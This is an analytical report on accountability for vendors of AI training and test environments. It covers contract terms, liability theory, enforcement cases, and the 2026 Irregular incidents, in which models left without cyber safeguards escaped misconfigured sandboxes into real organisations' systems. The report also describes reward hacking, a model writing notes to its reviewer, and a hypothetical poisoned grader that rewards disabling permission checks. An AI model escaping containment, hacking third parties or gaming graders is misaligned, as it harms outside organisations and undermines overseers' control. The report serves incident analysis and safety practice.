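Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act will require a company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools, services, components and processes. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help that the company needs to comply with the Act. The Act's preamble mentions suppliers who contribute to model training, so an environment vendor could be covered. But buying environments for a general-purpose model doesn't in itself make a developer the provider of a high-risk system, and the article doesn't require a warranty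 that the goods are sound. It also exempts most tools published under free and open-source licences. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under other safety laws, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

### What Anthropic asks for and what Scale AI offers

Anthropic asks the supplier to promise that its work will be "free from any viruses or other malicious code" and will meet the specification, whether or not the supplier knows of a problem. The supplier is responsible for everything its personnel do, including subcontractors and their agents, and must keep complete and accurate records. Anthropic may inspect the work before accepting it, pays only for what it accepts, and can end the agreement immediately if a warranty turns out to be false.

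The promises about people are weaker. The supplier warrants that its personnel have the necessary skills and experience, but someone who rents another person's account may well have both. If the renter were a North Korean worker, the supplier would probably have broken a separate promise to obey the law, since paying such workers can violate sanctions.

Anthropic's terms also limit what each side can recover. Neither party owes the other for lost profits or for indirect losses, and neither owes more in total than the price of the contract. There are exceptions, including fraud, breaches of the security terms, and the supplier's duty to indemnify Anthropic, meaning to cover its costs, when a third party makes a claim. The exceptions lead to some odd results:

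- If an intruder alters the 8 graders because the vendor neglected the agreed security measures, the cap doesn't apply. If a contractor makes the same changes through his own account, it probably does, unless Anthropic can treat his deceit as the vendor's fraud.
- If the trained model disables a permission check at one of Anthropic's customers and the customer sues, the vendor may have to pay the whole cost. For Anthropic's own wasted training, the cap applies.
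- The duty to indemnify disappears to the extent that a claim arises from changes the vendor didn't make or authorise. A buyer that repaired some graders would therefore need the vendor's signed originals.

Scale AI provides its services "as is", without warranties of any kind, and indemnifies customers only against intellectual property claims. It caps its total liability at what the customer paid or owed for the previous six months. It also tells customers to evaluate the accuracy of results themselves.

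These are Scale AI's default terms, and they don't apply to customers that have signed their own agreements, as large AI developers presumably have. Anthropic's terms are likewise a starting point, and a vendor with scarce experts could negotiate weaker ones. Under them, Anthropic owns whatever the supplier creates for it. That suits exclusive work, but a vendor that sells the same environment to several developers would need different ownership terms and might also ask for weaker warranties.

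### What the buyer would get back

Suppose the vendor delivered the 400 tasks under Anthropic's terms, and the buyer trained on them before finding the 8 altered graders. Damages would be capped at the price, $400,000. The Mechanize estimate that Barber and Denain cite implies that the buyer would have spent $960,000 on compute, so even a court award of the full cap would leave it $560,000 short, not counting the cost of any retraining.

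A court might award much less. The vendor would say that 392 tasks were sound and offer an $8,000 refund for the other 8. It would also argue that the compute is an indirect loss, which the terms exclude. The buyer would reply that it can't remove the effects of 8 tasks from a trained model and has to go back to a copy saved before the training started. Both arguments seem reasonable, and a contract could settle the question in advance by listing compute as a direct loss.

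Retraining could cost far more than the original $960,000, because developers mix tasks from many sources in one run. If the buyer trained on these 400 tasks together with 9,600 others, repeating the whole run would cost about $24 million at Mechanize's $2,400 a task, or 60 times the cap. A developer would lose much less if it saved copies of its model often or trained on new deliveries separately at first. Those precautions would probably protect it better than any contract clause.

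The cap rises with the price, so in an exclusive deal at $1.6 million or more it would exceed the cost of the compute. But if the vendor sold the tasks to five developers for $400,000 each, one contractor's 8 graders could lead to five claims at once, worth up to $2 million in total, while all five customers were considering whether to leave.

### Vendors that can't pay

A higher liability cap helps only if the vendor can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed "judgment-proof" people and firms, meaning those that can't fully pay for the harm they cause. In his example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so he takes too little care to prevent it.

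In Shavell's model, a person can spend x on care to reduce the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss L. It is best for everybody if he minimises x + p(x)L. But if he owns only y, which is less than L, he can't lose more than y. If he is indifferent to risk, he will minimise x + p(x)y instead, and so spend too little. If y is small enough, he will spend nothing.

A contractual cap has the same effect as a lack of assets, because the vendor's loss stops at the cap however rich the vendor is. Suppose a planted flaw has a 5% chance of reaching the buyer, and the vendor could cut this to 1% by paying a second person $45 per task, or $18,000 for the whole delivery, to solve each task blind. Suppose also that the buyer's loss is the $960,000 of compute and that the buyer always discovers the flaw.

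| What the vendor is liable for | Expected cost if it skips the checks | Expected cost if it makes them | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any planted flaw, up to $960,000 | $48,000 | $27,600 | Checks |
| Any planted flaw, up to $400,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | Skips |
| A planted flaw only if it skipped the checks, up to $400,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 | Checks |

The last two rows have the same cap, but the vendor behaves differently, which follows from a result of Shavell's. If people are liable for every accident, taking care only makes them less likely to pay. Being liable only for carelessness gives them a stronger reason to take care, even if they are too poor to cover the whole loss, because proper care lets them avoid paying entirely.

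A vendor with a low liability cap or little money may work harder to keep a promise to carry out a particular check than to keep a flat promise of no planted flaws, though the flat promise looks stronger. With a promise to check, the buyer gets no compensation if the vendor does everything it promised and a flaw still gets through. The buyer also needs evidence that the checks took place, such as signed statements from reviewers. A vendor that could pay no more than $360,000 would skip the checks under either promise.

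The assumption that the buyer always finds the flaw is optimistic. If the buyer finds only half of the planted flaws, the vendor's expected penalties halve, and the vendor skips the checks under both capped promises.

The contractor is much closer to Shavell's man with $30,000. He earned about $10,700 from his 16 tasks, so even if a contract makes him personally liable, he can't pay much in damages. Shavell also assumed that people cause harm by accident, but somebody paid to plant a flaw will compare what he could lose with the attacker's offer, and may not care about the contract at all.

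### Insurance, withheld payment and repeat business

One of the remedies Shavell considered is compulsory insurance. If the law or a contract requires a vendor to insure, its customers can collect even when it has little money of its own. Firms with few assets won't choose to buy enough insurance themselves. In Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of insurance spends seven tenths of the premium on losses he would not have paid without insurance.

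Insurance may also make a vendor more careless. If the insurer can see whether a vendor checks its tasks, it can charge careless vendors more. If it can't, a fully insured vendor has no financial reason to check anything, and Shavell's model predicts that it won't. Judging whether a reviewer solved a task or copied the answer would be much harder for an insurer than finding out whether a warehouse has sprinklers, though the reviewer's signed work would help.

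Anthropic requires suppliers to carry at least $1 million of general liability insurance and $1 million of umbrella cover on top of that. These policies cover things like injury and property damage, which probably don't include a badly trained model. A buyer worried about poisoning would ask for a policy that covers professional errors and deliberate acts by the vendor's contractors. It would also have to raise the cap on the vendor's liability, since an insurer doesn't pay a customer more than the vendor owes. If the cap in the invented contract matched a $1 million policy, it would cover the $960,000 of compute.

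A buyer could instead require vendors to have a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) found that such a rule keeps some people with few assets out of a harmful activity but also has a drawback. As his earlier paper explains, the rule excludes firms that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause on average but not for the worst case. Environment startups are often in this position. A buyer that wanted only rich vendors would be left with a handful of large platforms, whose tens of thousands of contractors create a separate problem.

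Holding back part of the price is easier to arrange. The buyer could keep 20% ($80,000) for six months after delivery, or pay it to an escrow agent, a neutral party that releases the money when the conditions are met. Escrow protects the vendor from a buyer that invents complaints to avoid paying. A vendor that passes two thirds of its income to contractors keeps about $133,000 from this contract, so it couldn't pay its contractors if the buyer held back much more than that. Withholding makes the money easier to collect but doesn't increase the amount, and a planted flaw may not show up within six months.

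Repeat business is probably a vendor's strongest incentive to be honest. If the buyer orders the same amount every quarter, the vendor keeps up to $133,000 each time. Losing the customer for two years would cost it up to $1.07 million, over twice the cap, and the buyer can stop ordering without going to court. The incentive depends on the vendor expecting to be around for two years. It is weaker for a startup that hopes to sell itself soon, or one whose customer plans to bring the work in-house.

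Shavell's last suggestions were to extend liability to other parties who can control the one causing harm, and to use criminal law against people with nothing to lose financially. Anthropic's terms follow the first suggestion by making the vendor responsible for its contractors. For criminal law to work, a prosecutor must be able to identify and reach the contractor, which is unlikely if he worked from abroad under a stolen name.

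### The form that federal software suppliers signed

The US government has tried something close to a standard warranty for software security. After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update of widely used network software, officials wanted suppliers to vouch for how they build their products. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the Secure Software Development Attestation Form, or "Common Form", in 2024. Federal agencies had to obtain it before they used certain outside software (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

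The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form. That person stated that the company:

- built the software in a secure environment, with measures such as multi-factor login and separate build systems;
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy;
- kept provenance records for its own code and outside components, as far as feasible;
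- used automated tools or similar processes to look for vulnerabilities, and had a policy for fixing them.

Signers of the form mostly made promises about precautions, as in the last row of the Shavell table, although phrases such as "good-faith effort" left some of the precautions vague. They did not promise that the software was safe. An executive at the invented vendor could have signed the form truthfully, because the altered graders came from an authorised contractor, through the proper system, with complete records. The form had one advantage over a private warranty, which is that knowingly lying to the federal government is a crime.

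The requirement lasted less than two years. The White House budget office (OMB) withdrew it on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs. Agencies may still use the form, and they may write contracts that require a supplier to provide a list of its software's components on request.

OMB called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and said that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. The two-page memo gives no data on how much the form cost or whether it prevented anything, so "unproven" seems a fair description of both the rules and OMB's criticism of them. Contractors may not have missed the form. The law firm Wiley observed in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the attestation had created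 some uncertainty.

A standard form lets a vendor answer once for all its customers, but it will contain only questions that suit everyone, and a form written for ordinary software has no questions about graders. Each developer that buys environments could write its own form, which would fit better, but a small vendor would then have to fill in a different one for every customer.

### Suppliers that paid for broken promises

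The US government continues to punish suppliers for false promises about security. Its main tool is the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to check whether its claims are true. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

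The largest cybersecurity settlement so far came on 3 November 2026, when the defence and aerospace contractor ILC agreed to pay $13 million. The government alleged that for much of 2018 to 2024 the company had no proper security plan and left out required protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). Consultants hired by ILC found dozens of gaps in 2018, and consultants found dozens again in 2024. ILC settled without admitting liability. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC's parent company said it had resolved the issues before the settlement.

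Other suppliers have paid smaller amounts:

- The biotech company Illumina paid $9.8 million in 2025 over products it had sold to federal agencies with vulnerable software, according to National Law Review's *DOJ False Claims Act Priorities* (2025).
- Johnson Controls paid $5 million in November 2026 over 25 contracts or subcontracts for building products and services, as Crowell & Moring report.
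- MORSECORP paid $4.6 million over Army and Air Force contracts and made admissions as part of the deal (Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*).
- Honeywell Aerospace paid $2,042,518 over a Defense Department contract, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026).
- A Navy contractor paid more than $500,000 after official assessors gave its security a score of −170, on a scale from −203 to 110 (National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Noncompliance Just Triggered Another False Claims Act Settlement* (2026)).

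Illumina's case is the closest to a poisoned environment, because the alleged defect was in the goods. Most of the others concern how companies protected the government's information, and nobody had to show that a spy had stolen any. In a private contract, a buyer usually has to prove how much money a broken promise cost it. The buyer could avoid this, as the government does, by agreeing with the vendor on a fixed sum for every check the vendor claims but didn't make. At $500 a task, a vendor that claimed 400 blind solves and carried out none would owe $200,000, even if none of the graders was faulty.

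*DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that whistleblowers started 11 of the first 17 settlements under the Justice Department's cyber-fraud programme. ILC's former director of security first raised the problems inside the company. He will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the settlement, and ILC appears to have paid another $180,000 to settle his claim that he lost his job for speaking up. The False Claims Act doesn't cover an ordinary sale between two private companies, so a reviewer at an environment vendor who noticed bad graders would have no such reward. A developer could offer its own. A reward of 18% of the invented contract would be $72,000, nearly seven times what the culprit earned from it.

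Some settlements involved companies that had not signed the contract. Swiss Automation, a machining company that only supplied parts to larger contractors, paid $421,234 over its protection of technical drawings (Justice Department, *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*). A private equity firm, Gallant Capital Partners, and the contractor Aero Turbine settled together for $1.75 million after reporting the problem themselves (Justice Department, *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*). Shavell had this kind of extended liability in mind. An environment vendor might conceivably face such a claim if a developer sold the government a model and passed on the vendor's false promises about its training, but nobody seems to have tested this.

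Assessors have been harder to hold responsible. The ILC whistleblower also accused an outside security company that had worked for ILC and was accredited to certify other contractors, but he has since dropped his claims against that company and against ILC's past and present owners. Arnold & Porter note that very few companies have fought such cases, so courts have had few chances to rule on the limits of the government's theory.

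The penalties are limited. Half of ILC's $13 million was restitution, so it paid twice the loss the government counted. On the same terms, the hypothetical vendor would pay at most $800,000, less than the buyer's $960,000 in compute costs. ILC's payment came nearly nine years after the alleged failures began.

The ILC case may also give vendors a bad incentive. Crowell & Moring warn that an outside assessment that finds problems can become evidence that the company knew about them. A vendor whose contract has a bare "to our knowledge" clause might decide it is safer not to get an assessment. The buyer would do better to require one and receive the results directly.

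### Delve and the value of a certificate

Many companies ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report instead of relying on their word. In the report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on the supplier's controls in areas such as security and privacy. Delve, a startup, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of helping to produce audits with little substance.

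The accusation came from *Delve*, a post by DeepDelver, who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients and drew on a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the post alleged that audit conclusions existed before the observation period had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence was missing, for example on who had access to systems. If this is true, hundreds of companies may have shown their customers certificates they had not earned.

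Delve denies the allegations. It told critics that it doesn't issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the post called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. In April its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the episode a "targeted cyberattack" by somebody who had bought the service under false pretences and stolen company data, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. He admitted that Delve "grew too fast" and fell short of its own standards, and offered customers free repeat audits and a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

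Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. Kaushik could be right about how the data got out even if the reports are unsound. By offering new auditors, he might be admitting that the old ones weren't good enough, or only trying to calm customers. Even if Delve is right that the auditors alone are responsible, the customers who relied on the reports are no better off.

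Even an honest report has this weakness, because the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, while the customer relying on the report has no say. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends that customers ask which systems the report covers, when the testing took place and how independent the auditor was. It also relays a warning that companies that relied on a bad report may end up liable.

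For environments, the most important question about an audit is what it covers. A SOC 2 report on the invented vendor might accurately describe its logins and backups but cover none of its graders. The buyer could learn more by hiring its own auditor, with a contractual right to pick ten tasks at random and see the reviewer's own solution to each. The vendor couldn't prepare the sample in advance, and if reviewers had skipped half of the blind solves they signed for, the auditor would almost certainly pick at least one of the skipped tasks.

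## Irregular's misconfigured test environments: one vendor, several developers

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real organisations' computer systems from test environments supplied by a single vendor, Irregular. The environments should have had no internet connection, but somebody had accidentally left one open. Nobody has publicly claimed that anyone at Irregular did this deliberately. The developers were testing the models at the time, not training them.

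The case is still strong evidence on vendor accountability. The developers already knew who had supplied the environments, which is what a signature is supposed to tell them. Several competitors had bought from the same vendor and run into the same fault, as they might if a vendor resold a poisoned environment. Most of the companies also published dates, so readers can see how much knowing the supplier helped.

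Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). Developers hire it to find out how much an unreleased model could help a hacker. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The developers switch off the model's cyber safeguards beforehand to measure what it can do without them. The sealed environment was therefore the main protection for everybody outside it.

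### Months to find the fault, days to reach the vendor

Anthropic found the fault after an unrelated incident led it to review its own cybersecurity tests. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and got into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it examined 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, across three separate incidents, Claude had got into the systems of three organisations.

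| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known incident, which Anthropic's first review missed |
| April | Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic found in July |
| May | Google's incidents |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies the three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
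| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms an incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | News breaks of Google's confirmation |

The fault went unnoticed for about six months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed anything. Once Anthropic looked, it found the three incidents in a day. It already knew whose environments they were, and it told Irregular the following Monday. A signature on each environment would not have revealed the fault sooner, because the environments really did come from Irregular.

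Reading transcripts was a poor way to find the fault. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at 1 in 10,000, someone reading transcripts at random would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including a bad one. But the internet connection was presumably open in every run of an affected test, so a short script that tried to load an outside website before the first run would have found it. There is no equally simple test for an altered grader.

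The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught a similar problem. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI began an evaluation on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI had reason to watch its connection because it knew the connection was open, while Irregular's customers thought theirs was closed and apparently nobody checked.

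### The incident that the first search missed

The AI agents that searched the transcripts for Anthropic's July review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of the runs contained the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs in four incidents, all in environments from the same vendor.

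Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring about open connections, which leave an obvious trace. But the same search would miss the 8 altered graders in the invented delivery, because a model that has earned points for disabling a permission check leaves no web address behind.

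### How the other customers found out

Irregular warned OpenAI, another of its customers, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face had indirectly led to this warning, so OpenAI learned of a second incident within eight days of its own disclosure. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular says it told all the relevant developers in late July. If so, a vendor can warn all its customers within days.

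But the vendor can only pass on a warning after somebody has noticed the fault. If anyone had spotted the January run at the time, Irregular could have closed the connection before Google's tests in May.

The public found out much more slowly, over the seven weeks between Anthropic's announcement and Google's confirmation. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined to say whether the same fault had affected other clients. It had affected at least one, Google, whose incidents dated from May. If Irregular's later statement is right, the company had already told Google by then.

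Irregular published its postmortem later in August and wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments "from all relevant customers". But Google's confirmation came in September. Irregular may not have counted Google as a relevant customer, or its statement may have been wrong.

Irregular may also have had little choice but to keep quiet, if its contracts restrict public statements as Anthropic's standard terms do. A vendor may lose a customer by disclosing that customer's embarrassing incident. But a contract could set a deadline, for example two days after confirming a fault, for the vendor to warn every customer using the same environment without naming the customer that found it. Irregular did roughly this with OpenAI, whether or not a contract required it.

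### "Misunderstanding" or "misconfiguration"

The companies agree that the environments were open when they should have been closed. They explain it in slightly different words:

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | A "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about |
| OpenAI, 4 August | A misconfiguration in the testing environment |
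| Meta, August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Irregular, August | Internet access "was unintentionally made available" |
| Irregular's chief executive, 3 November | Human error and time pressure |

Meta's explanation, from a spokesperson cited in Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, blames the vendor more plainly than the others do. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) was corrected on the same point and now attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

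The choice of word could matter in a dispute. If Irregular had agreed to seal the environments and an engineer got a setting wrong, it delivered something that didn't meet the specification, and Anthropic's standard terms enforce the promise to meet a specification most clearly. If the two companies had never properly agreed whether the internet would be on, there may have been no specification to break.

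There is some evidence for both versions. Irregular thinks internet access is sometimes "critical for realistic evaluations", and it plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with customers, which suggests that the old process was loose. But its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation guards "were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. That sounds as though the intention was clear and somebody failed to carry it out. Anthropic must have believed that the environments were sealed, because it told Claude so in its prompt.

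A short signed record would have settled the question. Before each batch of runs, the two companies could have signed something like this invented example:

```
test:              CTF-12
internet access:   none
how checked:       tried 3 outside addresses, all failed
checked by:        vendor engineer 4, buyer engineer 2
checked at:        2026-04-02 09:10 UTC, before run 1
```

It would probably also have prevented the incidents, because anyone filling in the third line honestly would have discovered the open connection. Signing the environment's files would not have prevented them.

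### Irregular's postmortem and its critics

Irregular's August post concentrates on one exercise, in which its engineers gave the target an invented company name that matched a real website's domain. Irregular attributed this to "human oversight", meaning a mistake. It says it normally checks that no real company uses a name, but missed this one because the domain wasn't widely known. With the connection open, a few models targeted the real site.

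Irregular says it disabled the exercise, reviewed the logs and made sure the affected parties were notified. It also promised more manual review of what models do, an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, repeated checks of invented names, and a white paper on best practice. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular had meanwhile cut off internet access for every model it tests. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular's post gives few details of the fixes.

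Security experts were harsher. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, calling Irregular's post "full of excuses". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that it gave no dates, didn't say who was responsible for the promised changes and gave outsiders no way to check whether they had worked. AISI, by contrast, had named the models in its own incidents, counted the unsanctioned actions and said when it detected them.

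Irregular traced the whole affair to a single exercise and argued that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Woodward's best point is his reply that several incidents can share a cause and still be several incidents. Anthropic's account supports him, because its three July incidents took place in three different fictional scenarios. The matching name explains only one of them, but all three involved the open connection.

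Outsiders can't tell how many organisations the models got into. Anthropic reported four incidents, OpenAI one website, Meta one company and Google three systems. Some of these may be the same site, since Irregular says several customers' models targeted the one with the matching name. Only Irregular could easily combine the developers' lists.

Some of the criticism goes too far. Rechecking invented names might catch one that the first check missed, although Woodward said it would directly help only when somebody registers a matching domain after the exercise is designed. Irregular's post mentions notifying the affected third parties in one sentence, although The Record says it didn't.

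Lahav said in November that the fix was "very straightforward" and took place on "the same day where everything happened". He probably meant the day Irregular learned of the fault. The fault had existed since at least January, so the quick repair is little evidence of how well Irregular was looking for problems.

### Anthropic takes responsibility for the fixes

Anthropic named Irregular and thanked it for its cooperation. Although the vendor had made a mistake, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It listed precautions that either company could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs during it. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admitted that the company's security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations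 above all".

This seems the sensible way for a buyer to divide the work. Irregular can repair only its own environments, while Anthropic can check those of every vendor it uses. Anthropic had also decided to switch off the safeguards and had written the prompt that turned out to be false. Taking on the repairs added little to its legal exposure, since it promised better checks and offered no compensation.

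Blaming the vendor's mistake also made it easier to overlook the models' part in the incidents. In July Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. In September it partly withdrew that claim, having rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence they saw. It concluded that the models had been too ready to believe they were in a simulation and too willing to risk harm to finish the task.

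Anthropic also tested several models in a simulation of one incident. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The models faced the same simulated fault, so the difference came from the models. Constantin's reading, that the pattern was substantially one problem at one supplier, is therefore incomplete. The open connection was necessary for the incidents, but what happened next depended on the model.

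A developer that traced a model's bad habit to an altered grader would also be tempted to stop there, because the vendor's contractor would be an obvious culprit. The developer might never ask why its own reviewers had accepted the grader or why the habit had spread so easily to other tasks.

### What Anthropic now asks of outside evaluators

On 31 August Anthropic published a set of practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

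- Tests run in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model itself, and somebody verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the model under test tries to get out of the environment under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. The evaluator also confirms that the exercise has a solution.
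- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope, and it gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor that knows the limits follows each run as it happens. If the model crosses them, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

The rule about wording is clever because an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. A claim about the environment becomes false if the vendor misconfigures it, and the model may then misread what it finds. Checking that an exercise has a solution matters because, as Anthropic explains, a model that can't complete an exercise often looks for other ways to do it.

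When a test needs the internet, Anthropic says it will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope. This accommodates Irregular's argument that sealed tests are less realistic. Bloomberg reports that AISI holds a similar view.

Irregular says customers typically get results within 48 to 72 hours, and Lahav blamed time pressure for the error. The developers presumably have a lot of influence over those deadlines. Anthropic would like partners to test the environment at length before starting, so it may have to accept later results or send its requests earlier.

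In August Anthropic said it had "asked" evaluators to commit to the practices. By 9 September it was describing requirements that partners must meet before running pre-release models without cyber safeguards. It doesn't appear to have said what would happen to a partner that broke them.

Anthropic wants evaluators to test and monitor the environment. Its list of practices doesn't cover who built the environment, signatures, background checks or damages, which is reasonable after a mistake in the set-up. The same checks would also stop some planted flaws, such as a setting that secretly opened a connection. The check for a solution works much like a reviewer's blind solve, so it would catch or miss the same altered graders.

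The practices also don't apply to most bought RL environments, because they cover only cyber evaluations by outside partners. Anthropic plans to extend the practices beyond evaluations, and it had already reviewed its own training environments in the spring.

### Consequences so far

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under the new practices. The pause covered every outside evaluator, so others lost work because of Irregular's error. METR (2026), another organisation in the field, said on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

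No developer appears to have announced that it has dropped Irregular. OpenAI said it looked forward to continuing the partnership, and Anthropic wrote that it looked forward to their joint work on security. Mercor fared worse with Meta, perhaps because its breach threatened its customers' secrets, while the Irregular incidents mostly hurt third parties. Another possible reason is that few companies can run tests like Irregular's on short notice.

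No lawsuit, regulatory penalty or contractual claim against Irregular over the incidents appears to be public as of December 2026. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta didn't answer Martin's questions about whether the affected organisations were considering legal action or whether police had been in touch. According to The Record, the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. The affected organisations had no contract with Irregular, so a liability cap agreed between Irregular and a developer would not normally bind them. They would have to decide whether to pursue the vendor, the developer or both, and the companies' different explanations would then matter a great deal.

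On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the wider problem, called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president testified about the Hugging Face incident and patterns across the industry. He published his evidence as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

METR is also investigating the four Claude incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic, announced on 9 September, gives it wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The agreement was initially set to last eight weeks, which would have taken it to early November, and the two sides can extend it. As of December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published any findings.

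Two other METR publications about Anthropic are easy to mistake for the results of the investigation of the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's August report, without the access that the new agreement provides. A report from 5 November examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the investigation.

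Anthropic says the agreement gives METR access to Anthropic's transcripts and employees, but does not mention access to Irregular's. METR may be able to establish what the models did and why Anthropic missed it, but not who at Irregular left the connection open.

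## Anthropic's 2026 freeze of its training environments, and how planted flaws hide among honest ones

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own training environments for ordinary mistakes. Its account doesn't mention sabotage, but the review gives buyers worried about planted flaws some idea of how many accidental ones a careful search finds.

### A month without changes

In February Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was training, kept writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments. Some prompts in its environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun writing these notes on other tasks too. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from a copy of the model saved three days earlier.

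A habit that some environments reward can evidently spread to environments that don't reward it. The buyer in the invented delivery therefore couldn't assume that its model would disable permission checks only on tasks like the 8 altered ones. Anthropic lost only three days of training because it had a recent copy and noticed the problem early.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated reviewers examined every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each flag, and people could not keep up with fixing or removing the flawed ones. Anthropic also discovered that misconfigurations in the software behind the environments had caused some runs to accidentally train on the model's private reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide what it is thinking.

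In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. It required every environment to conform to an agreed specification, asked the people responsible for each one to test and repair it, and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Flagged environments had to be fixed and then pass the new review, which Anthropic calls re-certification, before they could enter another training run.

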